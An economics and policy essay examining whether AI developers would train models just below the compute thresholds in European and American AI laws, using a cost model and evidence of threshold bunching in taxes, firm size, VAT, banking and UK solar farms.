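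A more practical problem is that the original developer may never have published its training compute. Anyone can count an open model's parameters, but the 6ND formula also requires the number of training tokens, which developers don't always disclose. The guidelines give the firm a substitute figure for deciding whether it is a provider, and here it would clearly be one, but they give no substitute for the original model's compute when calculating the total. An honest firm would make the best estimate it could and document the uncertainty, and the 30% margin was designed for that. Because the firm used 9 × 10^24 FLOP itself, any estimate above 10^24 for the original model would put the total over the threshold.

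Case B triggers nothing under the American laws, for the same reason as case A. If every number were ten times larger, the firm would start with an open model trained on 3 × 10^25 operations and add 9 × 10^25 of its own. The result would be a frontier model under SB 53, because the total of 1.2 × 10^26 includes the original run. The original developer would not have trained a frontier model or intended to. The firm itself would have used less than 10^26, so it would be a frontier developer only if the original run counts as computing that it "has used".

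California will soon have a chance to clear this up. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027 and must cover who counts as a frontier developer as well as what counts as a frontier model. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to make any fix.

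## When it pays to train just below a threshold

A developer that must legally count all its training toward a threshold can still stay below it by training less. It saves the cost of complying and part of its computing bill, but ends up with a weaker model. A short calculation shows which developers would find that worthwhile in theory, but it isn't evidence of what any developer has done.

### The cost of stopping short

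Suppose a developer trains a model with c FLOP. The model is worth A·ln(c) to it, where A is an amount of money and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns: each doubling of compute adds the same value (about 0.69A) but costs twice as much as the doubling before. Compute costs p dollars per FLOP. If c exceeds the threshold T, the developer also pays a fixed compliance cost, K. Its net gain is

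A·ln(c) − p·c − K, with K paid only if c > T

Without K, the developer would add compute until the amount one more FLOP brings in, A/c, fell to its cost, p. The ideal amount of compute, c*, is therefore A/p. This means A equals p·c*, the computing bill for the ideal run, so an outsider who can't observe A can estimate it from that bill.

If c* is above T, the developer has two sensible choices. It can pay K and train the model it wanted, or it can stop at T. An amount in between would cost the same K for a worse model, and going further below T would lose more value for no extra saving on compliance. Stopping at T gives up A·ln(c*/T) in value and saves p·(c* − T) in computing. Writing r for T/c*, the net loss is

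A(r − 1 − ln r)

and the developer should stop at the threshold if this is less than K.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Meta got from an H100, and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. The true cost may well be higher. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at "tens of millions of Euros".

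Suppose a developer's ideal run is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% above the European threshold of 10^25. Its computing bill would be $20.8 million. Stopping at the threshold would give up $8.4 million in value but save $6.9 million in computing, for a net loss of $1.5 million. If compliance costs $5 million, the developer is $3.5 million better off stopping. The loss is small because the last part of an ideal run adds only slightly more value than it costs. The loss grows quickly as the ideal run gets further above the threshold, and for an ideal run of 5 × 10^25 it would be $56 million.

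For each compliance cost, the table gives the largest ideal run that a developer would cut back to the threshold.

| Compliance cost K | European threshold, 10^25 | American threshold, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.40 × 10^25 | 1.12 × 10^26 |
| $5 million | 1.96 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 |
| $50 million | 4.7 × 10^25 | 1.96 × 10^26 |

With a K of $5 million, no developer should train a model between 10^25 and 1.96 × 10^25 FLOP, and those who would have done so should all train at 10^25 instead. Economists have measured this kind of bunching around other thresholds. The same K has less effect in America because $5 million is small next to a $140 million computing bill. The result also depends on the assumed price of compute. If 10^25 FLOP cost $40 million, the top of the European range would fall from 1.96 × 10^25 to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP.

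### Published estimates of compliance costs

The $5 million is illustrative, and it is higher than the published estimates. The most detailed estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It covers evaluations, documentation and quality management under a draft article of the AI Act rather than the final Act. The parts add up to about €0.98 million for a model at 10^25 and €1.41 million at 10^26, or roughly $1.1 million and $1.5 million. The estimate assumes San Francisco salaries and a fair chance of failing the first outside evaluation, but it leaves out the cost of better cybersecurity and of fixing the problems that evaluators find.

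American estimates are lower and cruder. The US Commerce Department expected the quarterly reporting it proposed under Biden's executive order to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each (Rinehart, 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). Three trade groups called the figure far too low, and the head of a crypto payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. For New York's RAISE Act, Rinehart asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work (2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that.

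Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and New York has since rewritten the bill. Still, at an assumed $1,000 an hour, the rate of an expensive law firm, even the top figure comes to just $2.8 million. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that estimate is for different duties, those on high-risk AI systems. Illinois's yearly audits and the fees that will fund New York's new AI office would add to these sums.

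Small compliance costs can lead a developer to train just below a threshold, but only if its ideal run is already close to it. The Future Society called these costs "negligible", at 0.42% of the total investment in a model at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26. That comparison is reasonable for judging whether a developer can afford the rules, but total investment includes buying the chips and a year's salaries, so it's less useful for predicting whether a developer will stay below the threshold. For a developer who rents chips at the assumed price, the $1.1 million compliance cost is about 8% of the computing bill at the European threshold. That is enough to make staying below the threshold worthwhile if the ideal run is up to about 40% above it. If the developer bears the memo's full hardware and energy costs, about €193 million, staying below is still worthwhile for ideal runs up to roughly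 10% above the threshold.

### Leaders, followers and second crossings

A leading developer whose ideal training run was 5 × 10^26 operations would lose about $560 million by stopping at the American threshold. Developers behind the leaders have a reason to stop there if their ideal run is only slightly above it. In America these would mostly be large companies, since smaller ones are exempt from the heavier duties even if they cross the threshold.

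The developers closest to a threshold change over time. When *Training Compute Thresholds* came out in 2024, several models already exceeded 10^25 FLOP but probably none exceeded 10^26, the American threshold, so the leading developers were the closest to it. Setting a threshold just above the largest existing models, so that it covers only the next generation, gives the leading developers a reason to stay below it, at least for a while.

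Much of K is a cost to the company, although the calculation treats it as a cost of each model. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer writes one safety framework for the whole organisation and reviews it every year. It also sends risk summaries to the state, by default every three months. Only the transparency report is required for each new or substantially modified model. The law sets no date when a company stops being a frontier developer. A company that has crossed 10^26 once therefore saves little more than the cost of a transparency report by keeping its next model below the threshold.

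The deterrent mostly affects a company's first crossing, and it may be weak even then. If a company expects to cross next year anyway, staying below the threshold this year only postpones the set-up work and saves one year of running costs. The European threshold should keep more of its effect after the first crossing, because each model above it needs its own notification and evaluation, although a provider can use the same staff and security for all of them.

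The largest developers' public statements fit this prediction. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and published a governance framework designed to match the rules of all three states. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, point to the AI companies that voluntarily signed Europe's code of practice. The two legislators sponsored RAISE, so they had a bill to defend, but the signatures are decent evidence that large developers can accept such duties, though not that a follower training at 1.2 × 10^26 operations can.

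### Delay, liability and disclosure

Delaying a model's release could cost a developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a model will earn $200 million a year until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. A 90-day delay would lose about $49 million (bottom row of the table). None of the five laws with compute thresholds requires a developer to wait for permission to release a model, but some recent proposals would require a wait or much heavier oversight.

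InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would delay research rather than sales, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version itself. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the same month California's governor published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and for a state power to order emergency shutdowns. If a legislature attached duties like these to a compute threshold, K could be many times the published estimates.

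Delay also changes which developers are tempted to train just below the threshold, because delaying a more valuable model loses more money. Suppose K is a quarter of the computing bill for the ideal run. A developer should then stop just below the threshold if its ideal run is less than about 2.2 times that size. This multiple is the same at 10^25 and 10^26, so a higher threshold no longer narrows the range.

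Competition strengthens the incentive to train just below a threshold. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores writes that AI executives describe a race in which "every second counts", and argues that common minimum standards would stop companies from gaining by skipping safety steps. But a compute threshold applies those standards only to developers above it, so a rival just below wouldn't have to take the time to complete those steps.

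Liability and disclosure are harder to price. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a careless promise can lead to a fine. Competitors can also read the framework, which might matter more to a secretive company than the cost of writing it.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The logarithm makes value rise smoothly with compute, which may be wrong near the frontier. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, only five companies have been able to spend that much, and two of them lead. If customers pay mainly for the best model, a developer with a chance of leading loses far more by stopping below the threshold than the formula suggests. Other developers may lose less, because their customers weren't paying for the last bit of capability.

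The Future Society claims, without offering evidence, that compliance also improves a company's reputation and its access to business buyers. Even if that's true, it does little to offset K, because a developer below the threshold can get much of the same commercial benefit by voluntarily publishing a safety framework and hiring outside evaluators.

A developer's ideal run grows as computing gets cheaper. If A is $20 million, the ideal run at the assumed price is 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, and with a K of $5 million the developer stops at the European threshold. If the price halves, its ideal run becomes 2.88 × 10^25 FLOP. Stopping at the threshold would then cost it $8.1 million, which is more than K, so it pays K and crosses. A developer may therefore stay just below a fixed threshold only briefly, and smaller companies may take its place as their own ideal runs grow. The median forecast in *Trends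 in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26.

A training method that makes each FLOP as useful as two doesn't change the size of the ideal run. The model's value becomes A·ln(2c), which is A·ln(c) plus a constant, so the developer gets a better model for the same money. Some methods help more in larger runs, though. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with an invented method that gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25. If the gain grew steadily between those points, the ideal run would be about 11% larger, so better methods can increase the amount of compute a developer wants.

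The opposite happens if the developer needs a model with only a fixed level of capability, such as one good enough to answer customers' emails. Doubling efficiency then halves the compute required, so a planned run of 1.5 × 10^25 drops to 7.5 × 10^24 even if the law has no influence on the developer.

The calculation also assumes that a developer can respond only by training less. If it can replace some of the counted compute with something the law ignores, it gives up less capability, and more developers will be tempted to stay below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested thresholds as low as 2 × 10^25 in America and 2 × 10^24 in Europe for models made by expanding a smaller one, because that method could save compute.

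Limits based on other single measures have the same weakness. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses using pretraining loss to limit the pace of AI development. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect that measure, so a developer at the limit could put more effort there.

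### Do thresholds encourage developers to use less compute?

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), AI policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute is an especially bad basis for a threshold. He contrasts it with size thresholds in American banking law, which work against banks' general desire to grow. AI developers already want to spend less on compute, so a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) likewise warns that developers might game a threshold instead of addressing risk, though Cohere builds AI models and has an interest in how governments regulate them.

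The worked example partly supports Ball. The developer that stopped at 10^25 gave up $8.4 million in value but saved $6.9 million on computing. However, his claim is too broad, because a threshold does not tax every FLOP. A developer at 10^24 or 10^27 saves nothing on compliance by trimming its run by a tenth. Only developers who can cross the threshold at a reasonable cost have the extra incentive.

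Ball's stronger point is that improving efficiency causes problems whether or not regulators raise the threshold. He notes that about a year after the original GPT-4, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. If the threshold stays fixed, falling prices bring much of the industry above it. If regulators raise it to follow the frontier, small developers soon reach today's dangerous capabilities while staying below it. This is a serious problem for thresholds, but it would exist even if no developer ever trained less to avoid one.

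Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from later in 2024, accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argues that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous capabilities, would be far harder on start-ups. It also disagrees with Ball about where developers are heading, arguing that the leading companies are betting on more compute and that the most dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in the largest runs. Ball concedes that frontier developers aim for massive scale. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers use better methods to make the same model for less money or a better model at the same cost. Leading companies have good reasons to make the better model, whereas many smaller developers would be happy with the cheaper one.

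Transformer also calls secretly training a frontier model "vanishingly unlikely", because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be foolish to lie to the government about it. A simple calculation mostly supports this. Suppose a company could save $5 million by hiding a run, but would lose $100 million in business and legal costs if discovered. Hiding the run would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 5%. But most of the $100 million would have to come from losing customers and investors, since California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The argument also applies only to hidden training, not to a developer that openly stops below the threshold.

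Ball doesn't expect leading companies to hide their compute either. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he worries that other actors could evade a different kind of threshold, a know-your-customer rule that applies only to large purchases of computing. A customer could split a run over three or four data centres and stay below the limit at each, if the technical problems of training across sites could be solved. For an ordinary company, K here is the trivial cost of identifying itself, so it has no reason to split the run. The rule is meant to find customers who want to stay anonymous, and they would pay a great deal to avoid the check.

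## Firms that stay below thresholds in other fields

Firms and taxpayers in many fields stop just below legal thresholds, and economists have measured how many do so and what cost they seem to be avoiding. Their studies suggest how strongly firms respond to a threshold when they can, and why some thresholds have much larger effects than others, but the studies are not evidence about AI developers.

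### How economists measure bunching

Economists first regarded bunching as a technical complication, according to the World Bank's introduction to the method, which draws on a 2016 review by Henrik Kleven. Later they began using it to estimate how people respond to taxes and rules. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, developed a version for notches, using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. The method compares the actual distribution with an estimate of what it would have looked like without the threshold:

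1. Divide incomes into narrow bands and count the taxpayers in each. Kleven and Waseem used bands of 100 rupees.
2. Set aside the bands near the threshold, where people may have reacted to it, and fit a smooth curve to the rest.
3. Extend the curve across the bands near the threshold.
4. Count how many more taxpayers there are just below the threshold than the curve predicts, and how many fewer there are just above it.

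Suppose some duties begin at 50 employees, and the curve predicts 100 firms at each size around that point. The actual count is 250 firms with 49 employees and 70 at each size from 50 to 54. That is 150 more firms than predicted at 49 employees and 150 fewer at 50 to 54, so it looks as though 30% of the firms that would have had 50 to 54 employees stayed at 49.

What about the other 70%? Some firms may earn more from the extra employees than the duties cost. Others would be better off at 49 but fail to adjust, perhaps because they don't know the rule or can't easily dismiss anyone. Economists call these obstacles frictions. If frictions explain all the firms that remain, the range of sizes from which firms would come down to the threshold is

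range ≈ B / [h × (1 − a)]

where B is the number of extra firms below the threshold, h is the number the curve predicts at each size, and a is the share that frictions keep above it. In the example this is 150 / (100 × 0.3), or five employees. Without the correction for frictions it would be only 1.5.

The firm at the top of this range gives up the most to stay below the threshold. It should be roughly indifferent between staying below and crossing, so what it gives up is a good estimate of the cost of crossing. The calculation in the previous section can be reversed in the same way to estimate the cost of compliance. If the developer that cut back the most to stop at 10^25 FLOP would otherwise have trained with 1.5 × 10^25, the implied compliance cost is about $1.5 million.

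Pakistan's income tax was unusually good for measuring the frictions that keep people from responding to thresholds, because crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 6% at 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns 503,000 keeps 472,820, which is less than the 475,000 they would keep by earning 500,000. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of wage earners in ranges where earning less would have left them with more, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in those ranges, did not respond. Bunching at the thresholds was still large and sharp among the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without frictions, it would have been two to five times larger for that group and ten times larger for wage earners.

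A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule without notches, and the bunching at the old thresholds disappeared. This is strong evidence that the notches had caused the bunching.

The curve is the weakest part of the method, since nobody observes the distribution without the threshold. Kleven and Waseem chose how much of the data to set aside partly by whether the resulting curve looked credible, then checked other choices. They also had to allow for taxpayers who report round numbers, which can look like bunching when the threshold is itself a round number. In *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) question how much economists can learn from bunching about people's responsiveness, because the answer depends on what they assume about the unobserved distribution. A sharp spike at a threshold is good evidence that people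 respond to it, but the cost that economists infer from the spike is less certain.

### What firms give up to stay small

French companies take on several additional duties at 50 employees, including setting up a works council (a body of staff representatives) and a profit-sharing scheme. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties from data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007. They started with an economic model in which better managers run larger firms, so firm sizes would vary smoothly if managerial talent did. They then added the duties to the model and looked for the cost that best explained the actual distribution of firm sizes.

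Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties French firms take on above a size threshold cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, because French wages don't fall easily to offset this cost, so firms employ fewer people instead. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers lose the most, and small firms gain.

Part of the French cost grows with the number of employees, so it also affects firms far above the threshold. The duties in AI laws are closer to a lump sum, which is a small burden for a developer far above the threshold. Applying the French loss to AI, even in proportion, would therefore be a mistake.

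Disclosure rules for listed companies in the United States are a closer match. Many apply once a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, exceeds a threshold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory costs of being public*, found significant bunching below three major thresholds. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, they compared the distribution of company sizes with the distribution in the years before each rule, rather than relying only on a fitted curve. A company can keep its float down by, for instance, borrowing money instead of issuing new shares.

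Complying with the cheapest of the three rules costs an estimated 1.2% of a company's market value. In an earlier draft, Ewens and colleagues put the total cost of various disclosure and governance rules at 4.1% of the median company's market value. For a company worth $75 million, 1.2% is $900,000, close to the roughly $1.1 million that The Future Society estimated for a model at the European threshold. But $1.1 million is a far smaller share of the value of most companies that can train such a model.

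A threshold's effect on listed companies can fade. Some rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 begin at a public float of $75 million. Companies showed modest bunching just below that level from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The amount of bunching also depends on how expensive it is to hold the float down, which nobody observes directly.

Ewens and colleagues found that regulation affected private companies' decisions to go public more than listed companies' decisions to delist. That fits the earlier point that a compute threshold mainly deters developers from crossing it for the first time. They also found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed American companies, although businesses often blame regulation for it.

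The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, imposed extra duties on banks with assets above certain thresholds. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, estimated the cost of those duties from the distortion in bank sizes around the thresholds. They found that the cost was substantial, but significantly lower than banks reported.

If compliance were as expensive as banks said, they should have been willing to give up a lot of growth to avoid it, but their behaviour implied a lower cost. They may have exaggerated to influence regulators, or counted spending they would have done anyway. Either problem could also affect estimates of what AI rules cost. Trade groups said the US Commerce Department's estimate of reporting time was far too low. They may have been right, but researchers should check how the groups' members behave before using their figures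 to predict bunching.

### Firms that take on the duties voluntarily

In the United Kingdom, a business must register for value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, once its yearly turnover exceeds a threshold. A registered business charges VAT on what it sells and reclaims the VAT it paid on its supplies. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues studied tax records from 2004 to 2014 in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021). They found an unusually large number of firms with turnover just below the threshold, but also that almost half of all firms below it had registered voluntarily.

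Liu and colleagues' explanation is that VAT registration costs some firms much more than others. A firm that sells to other registered businesses can add VAT to its prices without losing many customers, because the customers reclaim it. If the firm buys a lot of supplies, it may save money by registering, because it can reclaim the VAT on them. A hairdresser has few supplies to reclaim VAT on, and her customers can't reclaim anything, so she either raises her prices or absorbs the tax. Liu and colleagues therefore predicted more bunching below the threshold among firms that sell mainly to consumers, face strong competition and buy few supplies, and more voluntary registration among firms in the opposite position.

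AI developers might divide in a similar way. Business customers may want to see a safety framework before they buy a model, while few consumers will ask for one. A developer that has already written a framework for its customers gains less by staying below a threshold, so there would probably be less bunching among developers that sell mostly to large companies. The analogy is imperfect because a firm must register to reclaim VAT, but a developer can publish a framework without crossing 10^26 FLOP.

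The study also suggests caution in interpreting averages. If half of the firms below a threshold don't mind the duties at all, the other half may be responding strongly, and we can't see that difference from total bunching.

### Smaller firms or smaller figures

Bunching in official records can come from firms that really are smaller or from firms that report a smaller figure. Under the French 50-employee rule, for example, far more firms report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns, according to IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a summary of research from a French public policy institute. Those firms may have stopped hiring at 49, or they may have more employees than they report.

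Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, concluded instead that a significant share of firms knowingly under-report their staff. They examined the different ways of measuring a firm's size and how the authorities apply and monitor the duties in practice. They found that whether a firm met the duties on staff representation and profit sharing seemed to depend on the number of employees it declared, not the number it had. A firm with 55 employees that declared 49 could therefore escape duties it legally owed, which is evasion as defined earlier.

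Their finding is a problem for estimates of compliance costs that assume firms obey the law, and IPP advises caution about several recent ones. Suppose a firm would have 54 employees without the threshold but reports 49. If it dismissed five people to get there, it gave up what they would have produced, so the duties must cost at least that much. If it only changed the number on a form, it gave up very little, so even a small compliance cost would explain what it did. No output was lost either, because the five employees are still working. An estimate like the 2.3% labour tax could therefore be too high, by an amount that depends on how common under-reporting is.

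Some British firms may also stay below the VAT threshold by under-reporting their sales. Liu and Lockwood reported suggestive evidence of this in *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (2016), an earlier version of the British study.

Researchers can sometimes work out how much of the bunching is real rather than misreporting. In Pakistan, employers report wages to the tax authority separately, which makes wages hard to misstate. Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in these reports with bunching in the incomes that wage earners declared themselves, and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real. Researchers can't make this comparison for the self-employed, who have no employer to report their income.

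A different approach is to ask how much firms would have to change their actual business to produce the bunching. Waseem did this for Pakistani companies in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. These companies normally paid 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover in tax, whichever was higher. The two amounts are equal when profits are 1.43% of turnover. Above that point, a company can reduce its tax by exaggerating its costs, which lowers its reported profits. Below it, the company pays tax on turnover, so exaggerating costs saves nothing. A company willing to exaggerate therefore has reason to do so until its reported profits fall to 1.43% of turnover, but no further.

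The combined returns for 2006, 2007 and 2009 bunched sharply at a profit margin of exactly 1.43%. For a group of newer, smaller companies with a profit tax of 20%, the bunching was at 2.5%, where the two taxes are equal for them. In 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, there was no bunching at 1.43%. In 2010, when the turnover tax was 1% instead of 0.5%, the bunching was at 2.86%, again where the two taxes were equal. It is hard to think of a business reason for profits to change with the tax rules in this way.

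If changes in real production alone explained the bunching at 1.43%, companies would have had to change their output by about 133% for every 1% change in what they earned from it. No business is plausibly that sensitive, so Waseem concluded that most of the bunching came from companies misreporting their costs.

Given these studies, a cluster of AI models just below a threshold in developers' own figures wouldn't prove that developers had trained smaller models. Outsiders would need to compare those figures with something the developer doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's billing records, or with an estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens. The French case also suggests that misreporting is likely where a duty depends on a number that the firm supplies and the authorities rarely check.

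### Solar farms of 49.9 megawatts

Solar power provides perhaps the clearest example of firms designing a product to fit below a threshold. Under Britain's Planning Act 2008, an onshore power station in England with a capacity above 50 megawatts counted as a nationally significant infrastructure project and needed consent from a government minister. Developers of smaller stations applied to the local planning authority instead, which was generally cheaper and quicker.

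According to the trade body Solar Energy UK, developers in England had built or planned 174 solar farms of 49.9 MW by the end of 2024, and had proposed none between 50 and 99.9 MW. Solar Energy UK wanted a higher threshold, and some of the planned farms may never be built. It gave a raw count without fitting a curve, but the difference between 174 and zero is large enough to need little statistical analysis.

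Bunching is so strong here partly because a solar farm is easy to shrink. A developer with room for 60 MW can leave out some of the panels and build 49.9 MW. It loses about 17% of the electricity but saves the cost of buying and installing those panels. The AI developer in the previous section that stops at the threshold similarly saves part of its computing bill.

The other reason is that crossing the threshold took time as well as money. A solar developer that crossed it needed national permission before it could build, and Solar Energy UK blamed the missing projects on the extra time and resources this took. None of the current AI laws requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The solar case is therefore a better guide to what might happen under a licensing rule than under the disclosure duties now in force.

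The planning threshold also encouraged some developers to build bigger. The law firm BCLP described many solar projects of around 150 MW in the national system, as well as the group just below 50 MW. A developer that has to pay for national consent can spread the cost over more panels by choosing a larger site. American AI developers have a similar incentive, because most of their compliance cost comes when they first cross a compute threshold.

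Some 49.9 MW solar farms may have had more than 50 MW of panels. The Planning Inspectorate's *Advice to Pegasus Planning* (2017) noted that the 2008 Act didn't define "capacity". That left room for argument because a solar farm's capacity can be measured in more than one way. The panels have a rated output, and the equipment that converts and exports their electricity has its own limit, which may be lower. Developers often install more panels than they can use in full sun so that the farm produces more on dull days. This makes commercial sense regardless of the planning rules, but it also lets a developer install well over 50 MW of panels and describe the farm by its lower export limit.

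An enquirer told the Planning Inspectorate, the agency that examines national projects, that they suspected a developer had understated a solar farm's capacity to avoid a national decision. The developer claimed 49 MW for 205,656 panels. That works out to about 238 watts per panel, and at 250 watts the total would be 51.4 MW, which is above the threshold. Whether the developer understated the capacity depends on the panels' actual rating and on which measure of capacity counts. AI laws can produce the same kind of dispute over whether to count the compute used for synthetic data or reward models.

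The government announced in December 2024 that it would raise the solar threshold, according to a minister's written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Solar Power*, 2025). It had consulted on 150 MW but settled on 100 MW, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The minister told the House of Lords that the planning route should reflect a project's size, impact and complexity (Parallel Parliament, *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025*, 2025). The change took effect on 31 December 2025 (Mills & Reeve, *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW*, 2026).

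The government's main stated reason for changing the threshold was that solar technology had improved since 2008, so a 50 MW project was no longer large or complex enough to need national consent. Cheaper computing could make a compute threshold outdated in the same way. It took 17 years to change the solar threshold, and by then developers had planned more than a hundred projects around it.

Frankham's *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers* (2026) calls the range just above the old limit the "solar dead zone". Local authorities can now approve projects in most of that range. If developers begin to propose farms of 60, 70 and 80 MW, that will be good evidence that the old threshold deterred them from building at those sizes. Many new proposals at 99.9 MW would mean that the bunching has moved to the new threshold. The early figures need some care because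 developers had a year's notice, and anyone with a 70 MW site in 2025 had a good reason to wait. Those delayed projects would make the first months after the change look busier than normal.

### What makes bunching large or small

How much firms bunch below a threshold depends mostly on how easily they can adjust, how well anyone can measure the result, how much crossing the threshold costs and how many firms are close to it. The scores below apply these conditions to AI by analogy, so they are judgements about how likely bunching is, not measurements of what developers have done.

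| Condition | Bunching is larger when | Score for training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of adjustment | Firms can change the regulated quantity cheaply and precisely | High, except for developers competing to have the best model |
| Quality of measurement | Firms report their own figures and authorities rarely check them | Moderate for bunching on paper; outsiders would struggle to see either kind |
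| Size of the cost | Crossing costs a lot compared with what the firm gives up by staying below | Moderate at 10^25 FLOP, low at 10^26 |
| Closeness to the threshold | Many firms would naturally be slightly above it | Low, because few developers train models this large |

Training compute is about as easy to adjust as the size of a solar farm, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance and can stop a run early. AI developers are also unlikely to face the same frictions as Pakistani taxpayers. Kleven and Waseem found that people with more experience of filing tax returns were less likely to end up in the range where earning more left them worse off, and a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run can afford legal advice on where the threshold is. The main obstacle to staying below it is competition, since a developer trying to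 build the best model loses more by giving up capability than a solar developer does by leaving out panels.

The effect of measurement is harder to judge, because poor measurement makes bunching below a threshold both easier to fake and harder to detect. European providers must usually at least document their compute, while the American laws don't require developers to publish it. A dishonest developer might therefore get away with understating its compute for some time, though the owner of the rented chips would have records that could expose the understatement.

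Bunching is even harder for outsiders to detect. Economists look for it in tax records because surveys usually contain too many errors for it to show up, and outside estimates of training compute are more like survey data. Suppose several developers stop at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and outside estimates can be 30% too high or too low. Those estimates could then fall anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If compliance costs $5 million, the gap above the American threshold should run from 10^26 to 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP, so the errors alone could hide most of it.

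The cost of crossing a compute threshold is modest compared with the other cases. At the prices assumed earlier, the published estimate of $1.1 million is about 8% of the computing bill for a model at 10^25 FLOP, and the corresponding estimate of $1.5 million is about 1% of the bill at 10^26. The evidence from banks suggests treating much higher industry figures with caution. A requirement to wait for permission would completely change this comparison.

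AI differs most from the other fields in how hard it is to detect clustering just below a threshold. Tax authorities and statistical agencies have records of huge numbers of firms and taxpayers, so economists can see a fairly small excess, but there are far fewer AI models to count. Suppose a smooth distribution predicts ten models in the band just below a threshold. The actual number would often be seven or thirteen by chance, and it would have to reach about seventeen before the excess looked convincing. Even if a third of the models in that band were there because of the law, the count could look ordinary.

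A French firm can also keep 49 employees for decades if its owner is content with that size, whereas the training run an AI developer would ideally do tends to outgrow a fixed threshold quickly. From these comparisons, one would expect a few developers to stop just below 10^25 FLOP and hardly any just below 10^26, each for perhaps one or two models.

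## What AI developers' training figures show

Public estimates of training compute can't show whether a few developers have stopped just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because too few models are near either threshold and the estimates are too rough. A founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reportedly said that most of the models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Avoidance of the threshold could explain that, but ordinary business reasons explain it at least as well.

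### How many models are near each threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI models and their estimated training compute. When Kumar and Manning wrote *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025, Epoch estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Counts for recent months run low because new releases take time to enter the database. Epoch's 2026 data were still incomplete at the 7 March update, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026).

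The two counts from April 2025 give a rough idea of how many models to expect near each threshold. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 cuts the number of models by a factor of 15. If the number falls smoothly at that rate, then

models above c ≈ 30 × (c / 10^25)^(−1.18)

where c is training compute in FLOP. The last two columns of the table come from this formula, so they are expectations and not counts of real models.

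| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Expected from half the threshold up to it | Expected from the threshold up to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 38 | 17 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

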